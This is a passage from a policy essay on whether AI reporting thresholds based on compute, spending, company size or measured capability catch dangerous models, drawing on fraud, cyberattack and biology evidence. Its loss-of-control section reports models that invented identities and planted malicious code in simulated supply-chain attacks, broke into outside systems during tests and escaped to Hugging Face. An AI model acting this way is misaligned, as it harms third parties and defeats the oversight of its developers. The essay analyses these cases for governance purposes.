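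Toner therefore recommends using the interval to teach infrastructure companies about coming attacks, build defensive software with the best available models, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Governments can lengthen the interval by encouraging developers to delay open releases or forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Reporting rules help with forecasting only if they cover the model in which the capability first appears.

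Toner concedes that the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability may be too short to prepare for some threats. In 2025, Toner thought that a model that needed a world-class cluster could often be matched on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. For hacking, AISI now estimates that the best open-weight models lag by only four to seven months. A utility can install patches in that time, but it cannot replace its control systems. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly warns that adaptation measures do not guarantee safety or justify risky releases by developers.

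The interval can also disappear after a model is public, if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, cite the elaborate software that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in autumn 2025. Building such software takes expertise, but once the method is known it spreads freely. There is no new training run to alert a regulator to the change.

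### Fraud and disinformation on ordinary hardware

Many frauds don't require an advanced model. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, measures how fast capable models are shrinking and estimates the hardware a person would need to run several kinds of harmful campaign.

For the first part, Puri downloaded results for more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. Puri then chose target scores between 30 and 50 percent. For each target and date, Puri took the models that had beaten the target and found the 25th percentile of their sizes, so a quarter of them were that size or smaller. At a target of 35 percent, this size fell about tenfold in a year. The trend was similar on the individual tests.

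The tenfold figure probably overstates the progress. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned small models to these tests. The 25th percentile would also fall if people uploaded more small models, even if the smallest capable model stayed the same size. The data are fairly old too. The paper cites web pages consulted in May 2025, so the year it covers seems to have ended around then. The best model on the leaderboard scored only 52 percent, so the trend covers models of modest ability.

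For the second part, Puri simulated four campaigns based on real cases:

- **Email fraud.** In 2015, criminals impersonated employees of Ubiquiti Networks and took over $46 million. The simulated version sends about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees over two weeks or more.
- **Political disinformation.** Some 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum.
- **Sexual blackmail.** The campaign generates about 100,000 fake nude images, a number based on early downloads of the 2019 app DeepNude.
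- **Voice cloning.** A model holds a live telephone conversation in an imitated voice, so it has to transcribe, think and speak within a second or two.

Puri ran small text, image and speech models on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and recorded the operations and memory traffic for each task. The text models were Microsoft's Phi-2 and the French company Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. Puri then totalled these for thousands of posts or images, randomly varying the assumed length, image quality and model size (up to 30 billion parameters). To be cautious, Puri widened the resulting ranges tenfold in each direction.

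A single V100 or Apple M2 Ultra desktop chip could handle most of the estimated range for each campaign. Neither chip was under American export controls. Ten V100s, which cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the highest estimates.

This is easy to check for the tweets. At two operations per parameter per token, 65,000 posts of 75 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model take

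65,000 × 75 × 2 × (7 × 10^9) ≈ 7 × 10^16 operations.

A chip performing ten trillion operations a second would finish in about two hours. The models also probably fall below the reporting thresholds. A developer would have to train a 30-billion-parameter model on about 56 trillion tokens to reach even the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The simulation shows that the need for computing power would not stop these campaigns, but it does not show that they would succeed, because nobody received the emails or saw the images. In the email case, Puri assumes that the attacker already controls company accounts, and gaining that control may well be the hardest part. The Brexit accounts did post their tweets, but the number of tweets is weak evidence of whether they changed any votes.

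Studies with human subjects fill part of this gap. Puri cites a 2025 experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and as persuasive as many larger models. In other experiments, people identified fake faces and synthetic voices only about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. These experiments used single messages, pictures and recordings, so deceiving a suspicious accountant through a long conversation may be harder.

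Evidence of harm outside the laboratory rarely shows which model was involved. The FBI recorded $2.9 billion in losses from business email fraud in 2023, but some of that fraud would have happened without AI, as the fraud at Ubiquiti did. The link to a model is clearer for DeepNude, a variant of a lightweight image model. People downloaded it over 95,000 times in its first week, and copies survived after the original repository closed.

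Puri also warns against restricting access to computing power to solve the problem, because legitimate work needs so much of it. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes between 10^17 and 10^18 operations, more than the 7 × 10^16 for the tweets. But Puri overstates the difference by saying that all the legitimate tasks examined need more than all the harmful campaigns. A day's transcription at a 20-seat call centre takes at most 10^14 operations by the paper's figures, far fewer than the tweets.

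### Cyberattack

The best measurements of how quickly a capability can arrive come from hacking. AISI tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model has to break into and take over. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it.

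The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Zero Energy follows many good defensive practices and, unlike earlier ranges, has no route planted for a model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. The run counts, times and costs for Zero Energy come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

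| Model | Range | Result | Median time and cost of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | Never finished; 16 of 32 steps on average | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 runs; 22 steps on average | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Failed every run | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
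| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours, $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so early access did not prevent the surprise. Progress has also outpaced AISI's forecasts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete doubled every eight months. By February its estimate was 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth over a year from about threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

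AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the network had no security team watching it and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results therefore do not mean that anyone with a ChatGPT account can break into a well-run company. Still, AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models, which OpenAI uses for models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

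OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the training compute of any model in the table. The ranges measure the pace of progress, but governments therefore cannot use them to determine whether a model below 10^26 FLOP could do the same. A developer can also build a model capable of hacking without intending to. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that these abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy.

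Real attacks have risen more slowly than test scores. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would transform hacking within months. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had since issued patches at record rates, but that there had been no comparable rise in attacks. In early November, officials were still waiting for such a rise, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026).

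Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They exploited no new kinds of weakness. One of the programs, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI says both criminals and state-backed groups use it. The two November accounts are compatible if attackers are mostly using AI to exploit old weaknesses faster and are not yet exploiting the flood of newly discovered ones.

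The NCSC says ordinary security practices would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The hacking programs are also easy to detect, at least for now. But many organisations have neglected those practices for years. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and calls for urgent investment.

### Biological misuse

There is less evidence on biology, partly because nobody can safely test whether an amateur with a chatbot could cause an outbreak. When OpenAI assessed its Deep Research system in 2025, it said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this as a sign that the adaptation period for that capability had begun. If open models trail the leaders by a year or less, that period has probably ended, whatever defences governments have built. However, OpenAI based its judgement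 on evaluations, and even if a model does well in those, a novice using it may still fail in the laboratory.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan emphasise this last obstacle in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* An attacker has to obtain materials, get access to special equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from text. Governments can make each of these steps harder by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous substances. These measures work whichever model the attacker used, and even if the attacker used none.

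They are especially useful against specialised biological models, such as those that designed working bacterial viruses in 2025, because a larger system may give no early warning of what these models can do. A surprise in biology could also do more harm than one in computing, because vaccines take much longer than software fixes, which a company can sometimes distribute within days. Pilz and colleagues list biotechnology among the fields in which defence may not keep up, even with the help of better models.

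### Loss of control

A model can also do harm that no user asked for. In September 2026, AISI published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the model invented identities and inserted malicious code into simulated open-source projects. The attacks touched no real systems. AISI found this behaviour more often in GPT-6 Astra than in earlier OpenAI models.

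The 29.2 percent figure comes from scenarios that AISI designed, and the rate in ordinary use could be far lower. But similar behaviour has occurred on real networks. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into outside systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. AISI has also published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by an agent in one of its routine tests.

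The adaptation period gives much less protection against this danger, which Toner explicitly excludes from the argument. With misuse, governments hope to prepare between a capability's discovery and its spread to criminals. But a model that escapes during testing can do damage before its developer has finished testing its capabilities, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. The public evidence comes mainly from leading companies' models, which may or may not be above the thresholds. A developer below the thresholds has no reporting duty that would reveal a similar escape.

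### Dependence on open-weight models

Governments can also be late to notice how widely people use a model. Open-weight models, including the leading Chinese ones, appeal to businesses, which can run them on their own machines and adapt them to their needs. They can also be much cheaper. On hacking tasks that both DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 solved every time, AISI found that, at advertised prices, DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's cost $12.50.

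A government that worried about relying on foreign models could bar them from public contracts and sensitive infrastructure, but a ban would not affect criminals who have already downloaded one. A stronger reason for concern than wide use, which is not evidence that a model is dangerous, is that companies need time to replace a model they have built products around, even if someone discovers a serious flaw in it. Reporting rules would give little warning of this dependence because they place duties on developers and do not require them to report who uses their models.

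### The costs of overreacting

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that drastic government action on AI has serious downsides of its own. They are most wary of measures that act on predicted harm, restrict toolmakers to stop other people's crimes, or bypass the normal legislative process. Their examples include the US government's old export controls on encryption and its criminal investigation of a programmer who released encryption software. Courts and officials eventually rolled those restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have criminalised sharing any bomb-making information online. Congress later passed a much narrower version.

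Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that programs for finding software flaws surpassed unaided humans years ago. Governments left these tools freely available, and defenders made them part of normal security work. They concede that earlier transitions were painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk from this one. They also accept that restricting advanced models may help for a while. But they object to relying on restriction, because a single breakthrough in cheap training could defeat it and leave an unprepared society exposed.

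This is a good argument for spending on defence, but not against finding out what models can do. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves want early warning systems and regard voluntary testing before release as a relatively mild measure. The greater danger is that officials overreact to a poor warning. The market panic over DeepSeek's R1, for example, was partly a false alarm.

False alarms would be common if a government tested large numbers of small models. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability, and that a test catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would flag about 54 models, about 50 of them harmless. If officials restricted every flagged model, most of the burden would fall on developers who had done nothing wrong. Small companies and university groups would suffer most, because answering a regulator takes about as much legal and technical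 work for a team of ten as for a team of a thousand. A second, more careful test before any penalty would remove many of these errors, but it would use up some of the time gained by early detection.

### Weak models used widely, or a few strong ones?

For fraud and disinformation, most of the danger probably comes from weak models that many people can use. Once a message is convincing enough, a stronger model adds little, and the 2025 persuasion experiment that Puri cites found diminishing returns from larger models. Pilz and colleagues expected this kind of performance ceiling to help smaller developers catch up. The attacks the NCSC saw in autumn 2026 look similar, in that attackers used cheap models to exploit weaknesses that organisations should have fixed long ago.

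Strong models matter more when the target is well defended. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, so a thousand criminals with a model of that level might not have managed a single successful attack on such a network. The most worrying cases of models acting on their own have mostly involved recent systems from leading companies. In biology, the number of attackers matters less, because one capable attacker could be enough. Today's strong models also indicate what weak ones may do later, so a government has to watch both.

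American incident rules are poorly suited to harm that accumulates across many incidents. California counts property damage as catastrophic only if it exceeds $1 billion in a single incident. Twenty-two frauds the size of Ubiquiti's would together exceed that amount, but none would come close alone. The rule also covers only frontier models, so it would not apply to a fraudster using a small open model.

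## Would lower or different thresholds close the gap?

A lower compute threshold would cover some of the models that reporting rules now miss, and thresholds based on spending, company size or test results would cover others. No single threshold would cover all of them, and those that come closest to measuring danger are the hardest to apply.

California's law sets out how to judge a definition. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department's annual review of the law's definitions must consider three practical questions:

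- Can a developer tell, before it trains or deploys a model, whether the law will apply?
- Is the test simple?
- Can someone other than the developer verify the answer?

A threshold could pass all three tests without tracking how dangerous a model is, so it also matters which dangerous models a threshold misses and which harmless ones it covers. The statute doesn't direct the department to consider those questions. It calls for definitions that apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", so the department could follow its instructions and recommend a figure higher than 10^26 FLOP. The department must also align its definitions with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. It can only recommend changes, because the legislature removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection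 Committee lists that removal among the concessions to opponents.

| Design | Known in advance? | Simple? | Verifiable by outsiders? | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, large developers only | Yes | Fairly | Revenue partly, compute rarely | Those from small developers, and very efficient ones | Routine models from large companies |
| A tenth of the largest run | Only if a regulator publishes the figure | Yes, once published | Rarely | Those with older capabilities that have become cheap | Few |
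| Spending on a model | Roughly | No, costs are hard to assign | With audited accounts | Cheap ones | Expensive but ordinary ones |
| Size of the developer | Yes | Yes | Often | Any from a small developer | A large company's minor models |
| Measured capability | No | No | Only with access to the model | Those whose abilities testers fail to find | Few, if the tests are good |
| 10^23 FLOP for biology | Yes | Mostly | Sometimes | Very small ones | Many ordinary research models |
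| Case-by-case designation in the EU | No | No | By the Commission | Those the Commission has not heard of | Few |

### A lower threshold for large developers

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June, mainly as a proposal for the US federal government. It would apply to a company that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending condition would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which is not subject to California's heavier duties.

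A developer could usually work out in advance whether it met these conditions, though outsiders would have more trouble. A listed company publishes its total revenue, but Google, for example, sells AI as part of its search and cloud businesses, so someone would have to decide how much of that income is "AI-derived".

One provision, which has no equivalent in SB 53, would apply to models below the compute threshold. Every six months, a covered developer would have to publish a risk report on all the models it offers to outside users and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. OpenAI's report would therefore include even a small model trained with 10^24 FLOP, if OpenAI offered it to outside users.

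However, the framework mostly copies SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. It improves on the law by making the theft of a model's weights reportable even if nobody is hurt, but loss of control would still count only if it caused death or injury. Under the framework, as under SB 53, OpenAI could therefore argue that it had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face, regardless of how much compute was used to train the models.

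A threshold of 10^25 would also miss DeepSeek-V3. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and says it may eventually make sense to add a threshold based on capabilities. In the meantime, a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

Anthropic at least gives numbers that can be criticised. OpenAI had published its own federal proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal described the pre-emption of state law in far more detail than its threshold definitions or methods of measurement.

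### The dispute over small developers

David Sacks has attacked the 10^25 figure since October, when a bill that he said Anthropic had written was circulating in Congress. He accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but 24/7 Wall St. quotes him as warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes, he added on 30 November that rich laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms, so the rule could help the companies it was meant to restrain.

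This objection is right about a compute threshold used on its own. A training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $10 million at 2024 prices. With cheaper chips, it would now cost perhaps $5 million, which many start-ups can raise.

Anthropic's published framework considers more than compute. A start-up that spent $5 million on training and had $20 million in sales would have no obligations under it. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta as the companies that would meet the conditions. That list is probably too short, since other large technology companies also train large models and spend billions on AI, but a small company could not meet the conditions.

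Sacks was criticising a draft bill, though, and a bill need not keep the framework's conditions. He was also describing what would "eventually" happen. The framework adjusts its revenue figure for inflation, but AI companies' revenue and spending are growing much faster than prices, so more companies would qualify each year, though they would still be large by any normal standard.

The wider dispute is about whether licensing protects established companies. In August, Sacks accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation and that licensing does not necessarily let established companies capture their regulator.

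The revenue and spending conditions exempt small developers, whose models a government is least likely to know about already. For monitoring below-threshold models, this is a more serious problem than the burden on start-ups. A laboratory with a wealthy owner could spend $900 million a year on research, sell nothing and train a model with 10^27 FLOP without falling under the framework.

### A threshold that moves with the largest training run

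A fixed threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. One remedy is to set the threshold relative to the largest run so far, for example at a tenth of its size.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models each kind of threshold would cover up to 2028. Kumar did the work during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation where Manning is based. Their method has four steps:

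1. They project the total compute used for AI. One source suggested growth of 6.3-fold a year and another 3.4-fold. They gave the second three times as much weight, which comes to about 4.1-fold.
2. They assign 40 percent of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to research experiments and to running models for users.
3. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one, Google's Gemini Ultra, took 90 percent of it.
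4. They assume that the largest run uses between 5 and 50 percent of a year's training compute, then draw models at random for each size band until they have used up its share.

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new models per year | 14–16 | 6–35 |

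Lowering the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would roughly double the number of models above it by the end of 2028, and revenue conditions would exclude some of those models. That seems manageable for a regulator with adequate staff. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites an Epoch AI projection of similar magnitude for the higher threshold, with about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

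The forecast is only a rough guide to regulators' workload. It is based on a database of "notable" models, such as highly cited, expensive or widely used ones, so it probably undercounts models, especially those well below the frontier. It also leaves out modified versions of existing models, but it includes models available only in China, which neither American nor European rules would cover. The three-to-one weighting in the first step is subjective, as Kumar and Manning say, and the data on model sizes stop in 2023. Leading companies may now be releasing more medium-sized models than those data imply, since Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

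A simplified version of their reasoning explains why the relative count is so stable. In their data, the share of training compute that goes to models of a given size or smaller rises roughly in proportion to that size. If the largest run uses M operations and takes a share s of the year's training compute, the number of new models above a threshold L is about

N ≈ ln(M / L) / s.

If L is always a tenth of M, the numerator is always ln 10, or about 2.3. With s at 15 percent, N is then about 15, however large M becomes. If L is fixed instead, N rises whenever M does.

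If the largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP, a tenth of that is 10^26, which equals the American threshold. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run would reach 10^28 FLOP about 17 months later.

| | Largest run 10^27 | Largest run 10^28 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Threshold at a tenth of the largest run | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| New models a year above the fixed threshold | 15 | 31 |
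| New models a year above the relative threshold | 15 | 15 |
| A model trained with 5 × 10^26 | Above both | Above the fixed threshold only |

The regulator's workload under the relative threshold has not changed, but the model in the last row is no longer covered by the rules, even though it is no safer. Better training methods make this worse. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year while the largest run grows fivefold, a capability that takes exactly the threshold amount today will take a fifteenth of the relative threshold in a year, compared with a third of a fixed one.

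A relative threshold therefore suits a government that wants to see new capabilities when they first appear, but is a poor choice for tracking dangerous capabilities as they spread. A threshold would have to fall by a factor of three each year to keep covering the same capability, from 10^26 to about 4 × 10^24 after three years. If the largest run kept growing fivefold each year, the formula above gives an increase of about 18 every year in the number of new notable models above this falling threshold.

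A relative threshold also fails California's first test unless someone publishes the size of the largest run. OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose the size of their runs, so a smaller company could not calculate a tenth of the largest. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and announce a threshold each January. This would work if every leading developer reported honestly.

### Spending and company size

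Several American bills have used spending to decide which models or developers they cover. New York's RAISE Act originally included a $100 million compute-cost condition and covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed both, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. The distillation rule would have been valuable because it covered smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build, and nothing in the amended law replaces it. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill, HB 4668, that has no compute threshold and would apply to any entity that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

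DeepSeek-V3 is far below California's compute threshold, but its final training run cost about $5.6 million, which would have just passed the spending threshold in Michigan's second condition. Whether the bill covered DeepSeek would then depend on the company's total spending, which it does not have to publish.

Spending is easy to plan but hard to measure. A company that owns its chips pays no rent for them, and a cloud provider may give a start-up a discount in exchange for shares. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Newsom vetoed, had a sensible solution. It would have covered some fine-tuned versions of large models if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, calculated at the average market price of cloud computing when the work began. Two companies doing the same work would then have the same calculated cost, whatever they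 paid. Research salaries and failed experiments are harder to assign to a particular model, and a developer close to the threshold would have reason to charge them to another project.

Dollar thresholds also go out of date quickly, because the cost of a given capability may fall about fourfold a year. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation, raising the threshold while that cost fell.

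Thresholds based on the developer avoid the problem of assigning costs to models. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million in yearly AI research spending or revenue, and more than 500 staff working on AI, alongside training compute above 10^26. To be covered, a company must also develop or control systems with frontier capabilities.

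Some of those facts are easy for outsiders to check, at least when the company's shares are publicly traded. A developer-based rule can also cover all of a company's models, including unreleased and distilled ones, so nobody has to argue over which operations count toward which model. The rule is a good way to close gaps within large companies, but it does not cover capable models from small companies, and a university laboratory or volunteer group may not have a valuation at all.

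### Measured capability

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to replace fixed compute thresholds with a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, would develop the definition with the private sector and update it regularly. Two models with the same dangerous ability would then fall under the same rules, even if one had used a hundredth as much compute as the other. A large model without such abilities would be exempt.

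A capability threshold comes closest to what governments care about, but before training, a developer can only guess whether its model will cross it. The cyber threshold in President Trump's June order is even harder to plan for because it is classified. Measuring capability also requires good tests and a serious effort to draw out what the model can do. A weak test misses dangerous models, and a developer that dislikes the rules has little reason to run a strong one.

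A testing requirement also has to specify which models it covers. If it covers only models with a dangerous capability, developers must test their models to find out whether the requirement applies. If it covers every model, a student who fine-tunes a small one for a class project must test whether it can help with biological weapons. Any workable requirement needs a simpler measure to decide which models to test, and training compute is the obvious candidate.

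A threshold based on pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text, might be a compromise between a compute threshold and full testing. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not pass each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. His proposal concerns the pace of development, but a government could also use loss to decide which models developers should report. A developer that reached the same loss with less compute would still cross the threshold.

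Kaplan considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but warns that basing a limit on it has drawbacks. The clearest drawback for reporting is that loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. A loss threshold set between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and its o3 would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed o3, the stronger model. Outsiders also cannot measure loss without detailed access to the base model and agreement on which text to use.

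### Lower thresholds for biological models

A separate threshold for biology is the simplest way to cover specialised models that fall below a general threshold. The rescinded Executive Order 14110 set one at 10^23 FLOP, which would cover Evo 2 and ESM3 but not Evo 1.

Lowering the threshold to 10^22 operations would bring in Evo 1. But a run of that size costs about $10,000 at 2024 prices, so the rule would also cover many university projects on enzymes and crops. It would still miss a model like AlphaFold, which took about 10^20 operations. Compute is probably the wrong measure at this scale, because two biological models of the same size can learn completely different things. A developer who kept the viruses that Evo's developers removed from its training data would use about as much compute and might produce a more dangerous model.

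A rule could instead apply to any model trained on substantial amounts of data from dangerous human viruses, whatever its size. Developers would know in advance whether the rule applied to them, and most protein research would be exempt. But outsiders could rarely check a private training set, and officials would have to keep a list of the relevant sequences up to date. The rule would also need to cover fine-tuning, since a second laboratory could add the missing virus data later for very little money.

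A revenue condition would remove most of the benefit of a biological threshold. Anthropic's framework lists biological weapons as one of its four main risks, but the framework would exempt a non-profit research institute with a modest budget, however capable its DNA model was. If lawmakers bring back a biological threshold, they will have to apply it to developers of every size and keep the duties light enough for a university laboratory to meet, perhaps a one-page notice and a short risk assessment.

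### Case-by-case designation in the EU

When the Commission considers placing a model below 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk class, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. These include:

- the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data;
- training compute, or a substitute such as cost, training time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
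- test results, including how autonomous and adaptable the model is and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users have access, and its number of registered end users.

This is the most flexible design, and the only one already in force that could bring a model like DeepSeek-V3 under the full set of duties. The Commission could consider distillation, unusually good data or heavy use by businesses without changing the law. A harmless model is unlikely to be included by accident, because someone has to make a case for including it. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment, but not until six months after the decision.

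It is weak as a reporting rule because the Commission has to learn about the model first, and nobody has to tell the Commission. Providers cannot predict the decision because it depends on officials' judgement. By the time officials decide, the model is usually on the market, and if it is open-weight, nobody can recall the copies.

The mention of biological sequences also covers fewer models than it appears to. Designation applies only to *general-purpose* models, and a model that does little except read and write DNA probably isn't one under the Commission's guidelines. If so, Evo 2 would stay outside the class no matter how high it scored on the other criteria.

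### What California's review recommends

The review that California published on 18 November 2026 does not propose a new compute threshold in its main recommendations. According to the Governor's summary, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of letting them write their own. Independent organisations would test models and verify compliance throughout training, development and deployment. The state would require more incident reporting and verified plans for containing and shutting down models. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, a power that LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) calls a kill switch. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

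Testing throughout development would cover models that are never meant for release, such as the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. No change to the compute threshold can close that gap. The state has also started to develop independent testers. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

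The phrase "all AI companies" leaves the legislature with the difficult decision of which companies to cover. Taken literally, it would remove the size threshold for the basic standards, so a three-person firm that adapts an open model for dentists would have to meet them. Legislators will more likely set some threshold, and the Department of Technology's separate report on definitions, due by 1 January, will be an obvious source for one. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, think it very possible that the legislature will pass something along these lines early in 2027. Any bill will face the same objections about small companies that weakened SB 53.

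### Should compute remain the first filter?

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for keeping compute as the threshold measure. They argue that it is the most suitable measure available for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a closer look, partly because outsiders can in principle verify it. In their view, passing the threshold should lead to a notification and then to tests, whose results should determine which safety measures a developer must take. They also expected regulators to update the figure and add other measures over time.

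Transformer defends thresholds as the best way to reduce the burden of regulation. Without an easy-to-apply filter, a law has to cover every developer or require every model to be tested.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, questions whether a model's risks change at any particular amount of compute, and concludes that the thresholds then in use were short-sighted and likely to fail. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that start-ups, universities and Chinese companies already have to make the most of limited compute, and that a threshold gives the largest companies a reason to do the same, because training runs below it escape scrutiny.

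The incentive to stay below a threshold is weak when crossing it only requires a report. A company that can afford a run of 10^26 FLOP is unlikely to accept a worse model to avoid filing a few documents. It might do so if the law let officials delay or block a release, as several current proposals would. The choice of threshold therefore matters more when the duties are stricter.

The critics have the stronger case on accuracy. Leading models have been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and outsiders have found it very hard to verify any developer's total. But most of the critics' evidence concerns models that a compute threshold misses, which is a reason to add other criteria for bringing models under the rules. Dropping the compute threshold would leave no practical way to choose which models to test for capabilities, and would give up a measure that still identifies most of the largest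 projects before they begin.

How lawmakers combine the conditions may matter more than the threshold they choose. Anthropic's framework covers only developers that meet both a compute threshold and a test of revenue or spending, which shortens the list of covered developers. The EU can also designate models below its compute threshold, so its rules can cover more models than the threshold alone would. A state that kept a threshold of 10^26 but could also designate any model after testing it would do more about unexpected capabilities in small models than a state that only lowered the threshold to 10^25. The state would have to limit this power carefully, for instance by publishing its reasons and allowing a quick appeal, because developers could not know in advance whether their models would be designated.

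### Why every threshold leaves something below it

A threshold has to use a fact that officials can establish at reasonable cost, such as a number of operations, a sum of money or a test score. The harm a model does also depends on who uses it, what tools they connect to it and how well the target is defended. Two models with the same score can therefore carry very different risks, and any figure low enough to include the more dangerous one will also include many harmless ones.

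What people can do with a model also changes after the count or the test, as they use more computing power on each question or build better software around the model. A capability test passed in March is weak evidence of what people will be able to do with the same model in September, and a developer has no reason to repeat the test if the rule applies only at release.

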